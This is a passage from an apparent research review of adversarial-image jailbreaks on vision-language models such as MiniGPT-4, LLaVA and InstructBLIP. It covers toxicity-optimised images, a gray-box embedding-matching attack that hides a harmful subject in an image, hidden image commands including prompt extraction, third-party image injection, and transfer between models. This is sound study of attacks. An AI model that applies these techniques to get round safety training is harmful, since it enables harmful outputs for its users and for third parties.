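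On these 40 requests, the images worked about as well on requests unrelated to the 66 sentences as on related ones. In the two related categories (identity attacks and hostility to humanity), the number of responses not counted as harmful fell from 120 to 65 with the 16/255 image, a drop of 46%. In the two unrelated categories, it fell from 121 to 67, a drop of 45%. With no limit on the image, the drops were 68% for the related categories and 74% for the unrelated ones. These similar drops are the best support for the claim that the effect goes well beyond the 66 sentences. Even the identity attacks covered groups that the sentences did not mention, such as religious minorities and people with disabilities. In percentage points, the images seem to have worked best on identity attacks, which the sentences were about, but that comparison is less fair because the model refused identity attacks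 more often to begin with, leaving more room for an increase.

The test is small, and Qi and colleagues designed the attack, wrote the requests and judged the responses themselves. They acknowledge that manual evaluation has no agreed standard and offer their results only as a proof of concept.

They ran this test only on MiniGPT-4. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) later tried the same 40 requests on two other VLMs, with a different kind of image attack and GPT-4o as the judge. On InstructBLIP, which also contains Vicuna, harmful responses about violence and crime rose from 12.5% to between 75.0% and 93.8%. On LLaVA, they rose from 15.4% to between 62.5% and 90.0%. Harmful responses expressing hostility to humanity rose less on LLaVA, from 44.0% to 50.0% with a perturbation budget of 64/255.

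According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI referred to their work in the safety documentation for GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input. OpenAI had found similar problems in private tests and added protections against them.

### Larger changes did not always help

A larger budget did not always make the model more likely to obey harmful requests. For violence and crime, the success rate peaked at 87.3% with a budget of 32/255, then fell to 81.3% with a larger one. For hostility to humanity, it fell from 73.3% to 53.3%. These drops occurred even though a larger budget cannot worsen the best score an attacker could reach on the 66 sentences, since every image allowed under 16/255 is also allowed under 32/255.

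The second drop could easily be chance. If the category has three requests, harmful responses fell from 22 to 16 out of 30, and the ten responses to each request are not independent. But 32/255 was also the most effective setting in a larger test. Qi and colleagues gave 1,000 further prompts to MiniGPT-4, taken from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and scored the responses with three automatic judges. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of responses with an ordinary image, 24.7% with the 32/255 image and 20.7% with the 64/255 image. The other two judges also flagged the most responses at 32/255.

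One possible reason is that the optimisation measures only the probability of the insults. Beyond some point, fitting those sentences more closely may not make the model more obedient, and may even make it less so. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar decline when they removed the limit on their images. The 32/255 image may also have worked well by chance, because Qi and colleagues do not report results for several images made under the same limit. The image with no limit also had a different starting point, random noise rather than the picture of a panda used for the others.

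### Why would insults produce obedience?

Qi and colleagues took the idea for their attack from prompt tuning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. In prompt tuning, a developer keeps the model's weights fixed, places a few extra vectors in front of the input, and adjusts these vectors by gradient descent until the model does well on examples of a task. Earlier work had shown that this can be about as effective as fine-tuning, and that a few examples can be enough.

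Changing a picture's pixels changes the 32 vectors that MiniGPT-4 receives before the user's text. Optimising a picture is therefore much like prompt tuning, except that the attacker can change the vectors only through the vision encoder. The 66 insults serve as the training examples. In this account, the model becomes more likely to repeat them and also generalises from them to what Qi and colleagues call a "jailbroken mode", in which it will produce many kinds of harmful content.

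This explanation combines two claims. Later evidence supports the first well, that an optimised image can work like a tuned prompt. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimised images to change how a model answers ordinary questions, then tested them on held-out questions. One image made MiniGPT-4 answer in Spanish 80% of the time, about as often as a written instruction did (79%). On LLaVA, the image worked 21% of the time and the written instruction only 1%.

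The second claim, that a few insults are enough to put a model into a general harmful mode, has been tested much less. The results on the 40 requests fit this claim, but they would also fit if the altered images disrupted the model's refusals whatever the target sentences were. Even blank images can do this to some VLMs, as the first section mentioned. A useful control would be an image optimised in the same way on 66 harmless sentences. If that image also made the model comply, the insults would not be the cause. Qi and colleagues compare their images only with an unaltered panda image, and they do not vary the number or kind of sentences.

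*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that the internal representations of harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks form clearly separate groups in VLMs. The separation between successful jailbreaks and harmless requests gives some indirect support for a distinct jailbroken mode, but it does not show that training an image on insults puts a model into that mode.

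### Toxic continuations

Qi and colleagues also ran a much larger automatic test with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. They had MiniGPT-4 continue 1,225 of the beginnings most likely to provoke a toxic continuation. They scored the results with Perspective API, an online service for rating comments, and Detoxify, an open classifier. Both rate six attributes, such as threats and profanity, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if any attribute scored above 0.5.

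| Image | Toxic by Perspective API | Toxic by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda | 34.8% | 29.1% |
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 51.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 61.0% |

These numbers are much more stable than those for the 40 requests. Across three repetitions, no figure in the table varied by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

The increase was uneven across the attributes. By Perspective API's scores, attacks on identity groups rose more than sixfold, from 2.7% to as much as 17.4%. Profanity about doubled, from 25.1% to 49.6%, while sexually explicit text rose only from 12.2% to 16.9% at most. The pattern was similar on the 1,000 provocative prompts. With the 32/255 image, responses flagged for harassment rose from 5.1% to 17.5%, but instructions for self-harm rose only from none to 0.8%. Qi and colleagues take the new categories as further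 evidence that the attack is universal. The sizes of the increases suggest that the images mostly produced more of the hostility they were optimised for, with smaller effects elsewhere.

The attack also worked on the other two models. With images optimised for each model, toxic continuations rose from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 52.3% on LLaVA. The LLaVA result is notable because this version contained LLaMA-2-Chat, which Qi and colleagues considered the most thoroughly safety-trained open model of the time. They had even kept its weights frozen to preserve that training. They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically protect a model that also accepts images. (They also tried some images on models for which they had not optimised them, and tested a method of cleaning the images, both of which later sections cover.)

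However, producing a toxic continuation is different from answering a harmful request. For a continuation, the model receives the start of an unpleasant sentence and has to finish it, so it has nothing to refuse. This task is also close to what the images were optimised for.

### What the text attack adds

Qi and colleagues also ran the 32-token text attack from the first section on the same two tests as the images. The text produced slightly more toxic continuations than the 16/255 image on RealToxicityPrompts (54.8% against 53.6%), but far fewer harmful responses to the 40 requests overall (45.5% against 67.0%). For violence and crime, the text's rate of harmful responses was only 24.0%, less than half the rate with an ordinary panda image.

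Two attacks that made the model about equally toxic had very different effects on its obedience. Making a model more toxic is therefore not enough to make it carry out harmful requests. The optimised tokens, which need not form meaningful text, may have confused the model about what the user wanted.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the text attack can also weaken a model's safety, but less than the images can. They were right to be cautious about generalising from this, because their text attack used AutoPrompt, and GCG far outperformed AutoPrompt within months.

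### Harmful text that ignores the request

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) argued in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* that images optimised on toxic sentences make a model more toxic but worse at following instructions. In one of their examples, the user asks for a computer virus, and the model responds with a harmful rant about humans as carriers of the virus but writes no code.

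Researchers repeated Qi and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4 and compared it with an image optimised to make the model agree to requests. They judged all responses by hand and counted only harmful answers that were relevant and useful. One test used 100 requests from AdvBench, and the other used the 40 from the original study.

| Requests | No attack | Image optimised on insults | Image optimised for agreement |
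|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 37.0% | 64.0% | 83.0% |
| Identity attacks | 30.8% | 81.5% | 66.2% |
| Disinformation | 53.3% | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| Violence and crime | 57.3% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 33.3% | 60.0% | 6.7% |

On AdvBench, the insult image was much less effective than the agreement image, but it still raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. Qi and colleagues had not used these requests, and the definition of success was strict. A GCG text attack reached only 50% on the same requests. The AdvBench result therefore confirms the original finding but also shows its limits.

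On the original 40 requests, the insult image did better than the agreement image in every category. Each image did best on the requests most similar to its training material. The agreement image had been optimised on other requests from AdvBench, and two of the four categories in the original test resemble the insults. The 6.7% for hostility to humanity deserves little weight, because it probably represents one response out of 15. But the overall ranking reversed between the two tests, so neither image is consistently stronger.

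When the agreement image failed, the model typically agreed to the request and then wrote something harmless. Wang and colleagues got the best result on AdvBench, 96%, by pursuing both goals and adding optimised text.

The results also show that toxicity and obedience are connected. On RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective API scored 72.0% of continuations as toxic with the agreement image, compared with 67.2% with the insult image, even though the agreement image's targets were not insults. A model that is more likely to follow its input may also be more likely to continue a toxic sentence. But the type of toxicity differed, with the insult image producing almost three times as many attacks on identity groups (18.1% against 6.4%).

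Zhang and colleagues found an even more extreme loss of relevance. They made images by Qi and colleagues' method and asked three VLMs ordinary questions about what the pictures showed. OpenAI's GPT-4-class models rated none of the answers relevant, compared with about 96% for Zhang and colleagues' own images, which were optimised on answers to such questions. Success rates on the 40 requests were high, but harmful requests, unlike questions about ordinary photographs, push the model in the same direction as the image. Tests with harmful requests may therefore make the model seem more obedient than it is.

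To measure obedience, researchers have to separate these cases. In *VisualDAN*, Liu and Tang (2025) tested their own attack on the same 40 requests and found that some apparent successes only repeated the request or gave irrelevant answers. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) scored failures to follow the instruction separately from both refusals and successful attacks.

### Continuing toxicity or starting it

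Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the training objective in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*. During optimisation, the model is given the earlier tokens of an insult and predicts the next one. They argue that this mostly trains the image to help the model continue text that is already toxic. An actual attack has to turn a refusal into an answer, often when the request contains no toxic language.

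The argument is plausible but incomplete, because the objective also includes the first token of each insult, which the model has to predict with no toxic text before it. In the "Shut up" example from the first section, that token accounted for nearly all of the initial loss. Still, it is only one token in a sentence of, say, 15.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of toxic text without an attack by giving InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 an ordinary image and inserting an opening for the model to continue. The share of harmful continuations rose from almost none after the least toxic openings to only about 20% after the most toxic ones.

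They then tested images optimised on the 66 insults against several collections of prompts. Detoxify scored 71.4% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts as explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% to 4.0% in four lists of harmful requests. If the objection is right, the images should work well on RealToxicityPrompts and poorly on the lists. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the worst possible safety score, first with an ordinary image and then with the optimised one.

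| Prompts | Explicitly toxic | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 71.4% | 24.0% → 43.6% | 27.9% → 53.4% |
| AdvBench | 1.5% | 14.3% → 48.3% | 9.2% → 15.9% |
| HarmBench | 1.5% | 22.2% → 39.3% | 22.3% → 28.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 4.0% | 15.0% → 40.0% | 16.0% → 25.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 34.7% → 43.9% | 12.0% → 20.8% |

The prediction holds on LLaVA-1.5, where the image added about 26 percentage points on RealToxicityPrompts and only 6 to 9 on the lists of requests. It fails on InstructBLIP, where the image added about 20 points on RealToxicityPrompts but 34 on AdvBench, even though almost no AdvBench prompt contains toxic language.

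Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe a marked drop on these lists, based on Detoxify scores. The InstructBLIP image reached 54.4% on RealToxicityPrompts but only 7.8% on AdvBench. Some of this drop comes from the choice of judge, because Detoxify detects abusive language and polite instructions for a crime contain none. GPT-4o's scores are more informative here, and they suggest that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the model.

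Liu and Tang provide another reason to doubt that the images only amplify existing hostility. They tried Qi and colleagues' attack on a smaller MiniGPT-4, with requests from 13 areas such as fraud, malware and financial advice. The average success rate rose from 39.8% to 57.1%. Hate speech, the area closest to the 66 insults, had the smallest increase, from 25.8% to 32.5%, while the rate for malware rose from 38.6% to 61.4%.

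Kim and colleagues also optimised their own images to draw toxic words from the model after harmless text. These did better than the insult images on every collection of prompts. On AdvBench, GPT-4o gave the worst score to 76.4% of responses from InstructBLIP and 47.5% from LLaVA-1.5. The insult images were therefore far from the strongest an attacker could make. The new images were also optimised only for toxic language, never for answers to harmful requests, so their success supports the original finding that training on toxicity can carry over to harmful requests. Some of the responses counted as successes may be abuse rather than help, because Perspective API rated 43.5% of InstructBLIP's responses on AdvBench as toxic.

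Other researchers have avoided the problem by changing the targets. For example, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes images optimised on pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers, so the optimisation directly targets the behaviour the attack is meant to produce.

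## Can a harmful request be split between text and image?

Shayegani and colleagues split harmful requests between text and image, and two open models from 2023 answered most of them. The text was a vague instruction about whatever the image showed. The researchers optimised the image's pixels until the vision encoder gave it almost the same embedding as a picture of the harmful subject, though the image looked nothing like that subject. With the most successful kind of image, LLaVA gave a harmful answer in 87.0% of attempts and LLaMA-Adapter V2 in 63.3%. The researchers needed the vision encoder to make the images, but neither of the language models.

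Shayegani and colleagues posted the first version of this work on 26 July 2023, a month after the Carlini study, and presented the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024.

### An instruction that leaves out its subject

Suppose a user sends a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the thing in the picture. The text does not mention a bomb, so the model has to take the subject from the picture. The request is harmful, but a filter that reads only the text would not flag it, because the same words could accompany a photograph of a cake.

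Safety training on text teaches a model to refuse requests whose words are harmful. Shayegani and colleagues reasoned that such a model might still answer if the harmful part arrived through the picture. They write the response as

Y = f([H_gen, H_harm])

H_gen stands for the vectors of the generic instruction, H_harm for vectors that represent the harmful subject, and f for the language model, which reads both as one sequence. The researchers speculate that the model treats H_harm as the missing subject of the instruction and answers accordingly.

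An ordinary picture of a bomb would supply H_harm, but a service that screens images could block it. The optimisation here therefore disguises a picture that would make the model misbehave anyway. In the studies by Carlini, Qi and their colleagues, the altered pixels themselves cause the misbehaviour.

### Matching an embedding instead of an output

The attacks in the previous two sections make chosen output texts more likely. Shayegani and colleagues instead minimise a distance between embeddings:

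‖H_harm − I(x)‖₂

I(x) is the vision encoder's output for the image x, and the norm is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The gradient passes only through the encoder, so the attacker does not need the language model or its output probabilities. Making an image typically took 10 to 15 minutes on a single GPU in Google Colab.

In return, the attacker gives up control of the wording. An output-based attack can target an exact phrase, but embedding matching only controls what the picture seems to show. The optimisation does not use the user's text, so one image can be paired with many instructions. In one experiment, a single picture combined several prohibited subjects, and LLaVA seemed to respond to whichever one suited the instruction. Images optimised to match such pictures had success rates between 80% and 91%.

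The notation is unclear about whether the attacker also needs the VLM's projection W. The formula for the image targets includes W, but the algorithm compares the encoder's outputs directly. The two versions agree when the match is perfect, because W maps identical outputs to identical vectors. But if the outputs differ by d, the language model's inputs differ by W·d, which may be larger or smaller than d. Only the algorithm's version is consistent with the claim that the encoder alone is enough.

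There is no numerical perturbation budget either. The equation requires that the image not look like the harmful picture, for example, but no step in the algorithm enforces this. The optimisation can start from noise, a white background or an ordinary picture. *Plug and Pray* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023), an early version of the work, gives an example that starts from a photograph of an aeroplane and ends with what it calls a noisy image of an aeroplane. "Benign-looking" here means that a viewer cannot see the hidden subject, though the changes themselves may be plainly visible.

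A disguised image can convey much of the detail in the original picture. In a harmless example, Shayegani and colleagues optimised an image to match a photograph of a man on a bicycle. When they asked LLaVA about the optimised image, it described the rider's backpack, helmet, blue shirt and black trousers. They conclude that a model like LLaVA "cannot distinguish" the two pictures because it receives only the encoder's output.

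That conclusion is too strong. LLaVA also called the scene "colorful, swirly", which probably describes the optimised pixels and not the photograph. In *Plug and Pray*, Shayegani and colleagues describe the matched embedding as a single vector of, for example, 768 numbers, but LLaVA reads a separate vector for each small square of the picture. The encoder they used for LLaVA divides images of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 576 vectors. Two pictures can have nearly the same single vector and still differ in those 576. The match makes a similar response likely, but confirming it requires a test on the full model.

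### Four kinds of target

H_harm can come from four sources. The attacker can pass harmful words through CLIP's text encoder, or pass a picture through its vision encoder. The picture can show the written words, the object itself, or both. Shayegani and colleagues call the words in the picture an OCR (optical character recognition) trigger, after the technique of reading text in images.

They chose eight scenarios from the uses that OpenAI prohibits, covering sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. Each scenario had eight adversarial images and two generic instructions, and they ran every combination 25 times on each model:

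2 models × 8 scenarios × 8 images × 2 prompts × 25 runs = 6,400 queries

The table shows the average attack success rate over the eight scenarios.

| Target of the optimisation | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of text | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The three picture targets worked in every scenario. Their success rates ranged from 71% to 98% on LLaVA and from 46% to 81% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. On LLaVA, self-harm had the lowest rate for all three.

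Shayegani and colleagues conclude that the combined target is the strongest, but the evidence for this is weak. If they divided the eight images equally among the four targets, each percentage in the table is based on 800 responses. The combined target's lead on LLaVA is then 17 responses, which could easily be chance even if all 800 were independent, and they were not, because they came from only 16 images and 32 combinations of image and prompt. The gap between the text target and the others is far too large to be chance. On LLaVA, the text target produced six harmful responses out of 800, while each of the other targets produced at least 679.

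They also adapted 12 instructions from AdvBench by replacing the harmful object with a reference to the picture. With pictures of drugs, the average success rate was 87.6% on LLaVA and 68.0% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. With pictures of weapons, it was 87.8% and 70.5%. These rates are close to those in the main experiment, although the instructions came from another group's list.

### Why the text target failed

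CLIP's contrastive training can explain why the text target fails. It rewards the model for placing a picture closer to its own caption than to the captions of other pictures. The embeddings of a picture and its caption can meet this condition and still be far apart, even though CLIP is supposed to make them similar.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that CLIP's image embeddings cluster in one region and its text embeddings in another, a separation known as the modality gap. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) measures the gap as ‖x̄ − ȳ‖₂, where x̄ is the average image embedding and ȳ the average text embedding.

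Shayegani and colleagues compared their drug-related adversarial images with written phrases by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. An accurate description of the hidden picture scored between 0.29 and 0.35, and looser drug-related phrases scored between 0.16 and 0.22. CLIP therefore ranked the accurate description first, as it is trained to do, but even that description was far from the image. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so 0.35 gives about 1.14. The optimisation stopped at a distance of about 0.3. If that figure also refers to vectors of length 1, the accurate description was almost four times that distance from the image.

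The cause of the gap is still in dispute. The embeddings of untrained encoders already lie in narrow, separate cones, and one account holds that contrastive training fails to bring them together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) instead attributes the gap to contrastive training in a space with many dimensions, where the embeddings occupy only a small part of the space. Liang and colleagues, however, had found almost the same gap, between 0.34 and 0.35, in models with embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The two findings may be compatible, because 64 dimensions may already be enough to produce the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts experiments in which no gap arose in low dimensions. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) notes earlier findings that narrowing the gap does not always improve a model's performance.

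Only the existence of the gap matters for the attack. Shayegani and colleagues speculate that an image optimised to match a text embedding ends up far from the region of real images, so the VLM receives an input unlike anything in its training. This is plausible because LLaVA's developers trained the projection on pictures and never on the output of CLIP's text encoder.

The attack may also have failed because the optimisation never came close to the text embedding, but the paper does not report the final distances needed to check this. Even a close match might not have worked, because CLIP's text encoder produces one summary vector, while LLaVA reads hundreds of vectors for the separate squares of an image. When the target is a picture, an image with a similar summary vector may well have similar squares too, but a text target has no squares to resemble. All these explanations predict failure,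 so the 0.7% result is not enough to distinguish between them.

### Was the disguise necessary?

The attack assumes that a VLM will answer a harmful request if the subject of the request is in the image, and that an optimised image can hide that subject. The success rates in the table depend on both assumptions, so a failure could mean that the model refused or that it did not recognise what the image was meant to represent.

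In an appendix, Shayegani and colleagues gave the models the undisguised target pictures with the same kind of generic instruction and report, with examples, that this reliably worked. So the models' willingness to answer did not depend on adversarial pixels. Disguising the picture helps only against a filter that inspects the image.

The disguise also failed in some cases. When the target picture contained the words "phishing email" or "identity theft", the undisguised picture succeeded but the adversarial image did not. Adversarial images generally conveyed words for concrete things better than verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns. For example, they conveyed "pirate" and "bike" strongly but "happy" and "story" weakly. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training data, which consists mostly of pictures of real objects. But "gun" was strong and "pistol" weak, so concreteness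 cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the weak words were rarer in the training data.

They also tried hiding written commands in images and asking the model to read the text. At the default setting, a hidden command to talk like a pirate worked on LLaVA in 12% of attempts, and a command to reveal its initial instructions never worked. The attack was difficult partly because the models had learned to describe pictures rather than follow commands in them. Even when LLaVA could read an undisguised command, it often did not follow it.

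Harmless wording may not explain why the models answered. If it did, they should have refused whenever the text was openly harmful. But two of the 12 AdvBench instructions still described an attack on people in the text, and with weapon pictures they succeeded in 81% and 89% of attempts on LLaVA and in 74% and 75% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, close to the averages for all 12. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that parts of some prompts remained malicious, and present this as evidence of how far the attack reaches. The pictures could equally have made the models less likely to refuse in general, as even blank images do in some VLMs.

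The paper shows examples of refusals but doesn't report how often each model refused the complete request as text, which is the most useful missing figure. The text target partly serves as a benign-image baseline, because it shows that the generic instructions rarely drew harmful answers by themselves, but it does not show that the models would have refused the same requests in words. That is a fair assumption for LLaVA, since a later version refused most of AdvBench in tests by Zong and colleagues. It is more doubtful for LLaMA-Adapter V2. *LLaMA-Adapter V2* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes training on 52,000 text instructions with answers from GPT-4 and 567,000 image captions, with no separate safety stage. If such a model already answers many harmful requests in plain text, splitting them between text and image adds little.

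### Safer, or worse at seeing?

The attack succeeded less often on LLaMA-Adapter V2 than on LLaVA, by about 24 percentage points for each picture target. Shayegani and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that LLaMA-Adapter V2 is safer. A model that does not understand a picture cannot answer any question about it. They say LLaMA-Adapter V2 has much poorer image understanding because its makers used fewer captions and had no separate stage for aligning images with text.

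Gao and colleagues call their model's image understanding "relatively weak" and say that it lags behind LLaVA. They suggest that the missing alignment stage may explain one failure, on a cartoon. But they used 567,000 captions, only about 5% fewer than LLaVA's 595,000. A larger difference is that LLaVA's makers also used 158,000 instructions about images, while Gao and colleagues used none.

Independent tests suggest the opposite. *LVLM-eHub* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared eight VLMs on recognising and counting objects. LLaMA-Adapter V2's average score, after scaling the results on each dataset, was 0.813, against 0.615 for LLaVA. It also scored higher on most of the tests of reading words in pictures. On *TinyLVLM-eHub* (2023), a smaller benchmark, its average accuracy was 51.8%, against LLaVA's 40.8%.

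These tests do not refute the explanation, because the two groups may have used different versions of the models. The LLaMA-Adapter V2 that Xu and colleagues tested had been trained on 200 million image-text pairs and on LLaVA's 158,000 image instructions. Their LLaVA had a language model of about 7 billion parameters, while Shayegani and colleagues refer to a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Which model interpreted images better therefore depended on the version, and a claim about LLaMA-Adapter V2 in general cannot explain the result.

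The hidden commands provide better evidence, because the models had no safety reason to ignore them. With the randomness turned down, the command to talk like a pirate worked in 62% of attempts on LLaVA and 8% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, a difference that refusals cannot explain. Shayegani and colleagues also observed LLaMA-Adapter V2 responding only to the text or only describing the picture, and they add that its smaller language model follows instructions less well. LLaMA-Adapter V2 was therefore probably failing at the task more often than declining it, though poor vision may be only part of the reason. Sorting the unsuccessful responses into refusals, irrelevant answers and plain descriptions would have tested this directly.

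A mismatch in the encoders complicates the comparison further. Shayegani and colleagues report optimising images for LLaMA-Adapter V2 on the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, but Xu and colleagues list the model's encoder as ViT-L/14, which is larger and has different embeddings. If the attacked version also used ViT-L/14, the images were optimised for the wrong encoder, and the lower success rate would not be evidence about the model's safety or its ability to interpret images. A 63% success rate would then be remarkable, because the attack is supposed to depend on knowing the encoder. The appendix may contain a mistake, or the attacked version may have used the smaller encoder.

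### What "black-box" leaves out

This attack is black-box for the language model and gray-box overall. Shayegani and colleagues could make an image without even seeing the language model's responses, but they computed gradients through the whole vision encoder.

How much the attacker gains depends on how developers choose their encoders, and many developers reused a public encoder without changing it. Of the eight open VLMs that Xu and colleagues tabulate, seven kept the encoder frozen. Three of those used ViT-L/14 and four used ViT-g/14. An attacker with both encoders could have made images for nearly every model on the list without using a language model. An attack that targets the output, by contrast, has to be computed through each complete VLM.

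The advantage disappears if the developer keeps the encoder secret. Shayegani and colleagues say their attack becomes "nearly random" without access to the encoder, and that it did not work reliably on Microsoft's Bing or Google's Bard. Fine-tuning a public encoder should also weaken the attack, since the new embeddings will differ from those the attacker matched, though they did not test how much fine-tuning this would take. "Black-box" therefore means here that the language model is secret but the encoder is known, which was common among open models in 2023 but not true of the commercial services.

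### Who judged the answers?

The paper gives two accounts of how people judged the responses. According to the main text, three volunteers read the models' outputs without seeing the inputs or knowing which target an image had. They knew only the scenario and counted an output as a success if it was harmful in that context. In an appendix, Shayegani and colleagues write that they did all the labelling themselves because so much of the material was harmful.

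The three volunteers may have been the paper's three authors. Or volunteers may have judged the main experiment and the authors the rest, but then "all" is wrong. The two accounts also differ in what counts as success. According to the appendix, a response must do what the prompt asked, so if the prompt asked for a bomb tutorial, a description of a bomb or its dangers is a failure. A judge who has not seen the prompt can hardly apply that rule. The success rates may therefore measure either harmful text in general or compliance with a particular request, which is a stricter test.

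The judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.8969. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of judgements that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if the judges had assigned the same proportions of labels at random. The success rates imply that about 55% of all responses counted as harmful, which makes Pₑ about 0.51 and P about 0.95. If the kappa covers all 6,400 responses, the three judges were unanimous on roughly 92% of them. So few disagreements could not reverse the main result. But a high kappa shows only that the judges applied similar standards. If the judges were the paper's authors, they knew what the experiment was meant to find and could have shared a bias.

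### Harmful answers without toxic words

Shayegani and colleagues wanted the model to answer a request that it should refuse, so their study belongs with the work on harmful queries. They set no target word for the output, and they note that a word search like the one Carlini and colleagues used would not fit their attack. The phrase "toxic embeddings" in their abstract refers to the harmful content that the image represents to the encoder, not to toxic words in the output.

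In their tests on LLaMA-Adapter V2, images aimed at text and an object together drew noticeably more toxic responses than images aimed at a picture of text alone, but human judges counted the attack as a success about as often. The average toxicity score from Perspective API was 46.7 with the object and 33.2 without it, while the human success rates were 63.3% and 60.4%.

Shayegani and colleagues also tested a case closer to a fixed output. An honest user asks for a cover letter, a shopping message or an email requesting a day off, while a third party has slipped an adversarial image into the conversation. In 1,350 attempts, they checked whether the hidden content appeared in the response. With pictures of text and objects combined, it did so in 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The third party chose the subject in advance, as with a toxic-word target, but did not set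 the exact wording of the response.

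## Do the images work on other models and with other prompts?

Adversarial images usually keep working with different prompts, but they usually fail on other models. The main exceptions are models that closely resemble the attacked one, including some versions fine-tuned from it. Transfer between models matters most to attackers who cannot get the target's weights, including nearly anyone attacking a commercial service. Transfer between prompts matters to attackers who want to reuse one image for many requests or who do not control the text that accompanies it.

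### Gains between three models

Qi and colleagues made images on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, then tried each image on the other two models using their toxic-continuation test, with Perspective API as the judge. The table shows the share of toxic continuations with an ordinary image and with each of the four transferred images.

| Image made on | Tested on | Ordinary image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
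|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |

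Qi and colleagues state that their main text reports only the strongest of the four images for each pair of models. By that measure, toxicity rose for every pair. For example, LLaVA's rate rose from 9.2% to 17.9% with an image made on MiniGPT-4. They conclude that the attacks transfer consistently.

The full results, in an appendix, are less consistent. Seven of the 24 are below the rate for an ordinary image, and all seven involve LLaVA, either as the attacked model or as the target. The 16 results involving LLaVA average a gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with 15.5 points for the eight results between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Both of those models contain a frozen Vicuna, whereas the version of LLaVA tested contains LLaMA-2-Chat.

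Reporting the best of four results exaggerates transfer, because the best of four would usually beat the baseline even if the images had only random effects. The best result is relevant only to an attacker who can try all four images on the target before choosing one. Selection does not explain all of the transfer, though, because the best image from InstructBLIP more than doubled LLaVA's rate, to 20.6%, and the standard deviation across repeated runs with that image was only about 2 points.

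### A small average effect across 21 models

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Are in This Image?*, tested the same kind of attack on a much larger group of 21 VLMs. They followed the settings of Qi and colleagues and made the images using one version each of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. On those three models, toxic output was 2.1 times as likely as with clean images. Across all the models, the increase was only about 5%.

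The first figure suggests that Tu and colleagues reproduced the attack properly, since the original results for the three attacked models give a combined ratio of about 2.3. The second is harder to interpret because they do not say whether 5% means percentage points or a relative increase, or whether it includes the attacked models. If it means points and includes those models, part of this small increase comes from direct attacks, not transfer. For GPT-4V they report only how often the model refused, which leaves 20 models with toxicity scores. One image from each of the three attacked models, tested on all 20, would make 60 combinations, of which three are direct attacks. If those three gained about 34 points each, as in the original study, they would account for 1.7 of the 5 points.

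Tu and colleagues found much better transfer when the goal was only to make a model describe a picture wrongly. They optimised images on a single CLIP encoder to match unrelated words, then asked 12 open VLMs to describe them. With a budget of 64/255, the share of descriptions that missed the main objects rose to between 50.5% and 87.5% on 11 of the models, and to 35% on CogVLM. The share was between 8% and 24% for clean images and at most 28.5% for images with random noise. Those 11 models included some with a different encoder, and Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder.

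Any wrong description counted as a success in that test, whereas a jailbreak has to push the model towards one particular kind of text. An image may therefore cause many models to give wrong descriptions but jailbreak only one of them.

### More than 40 models

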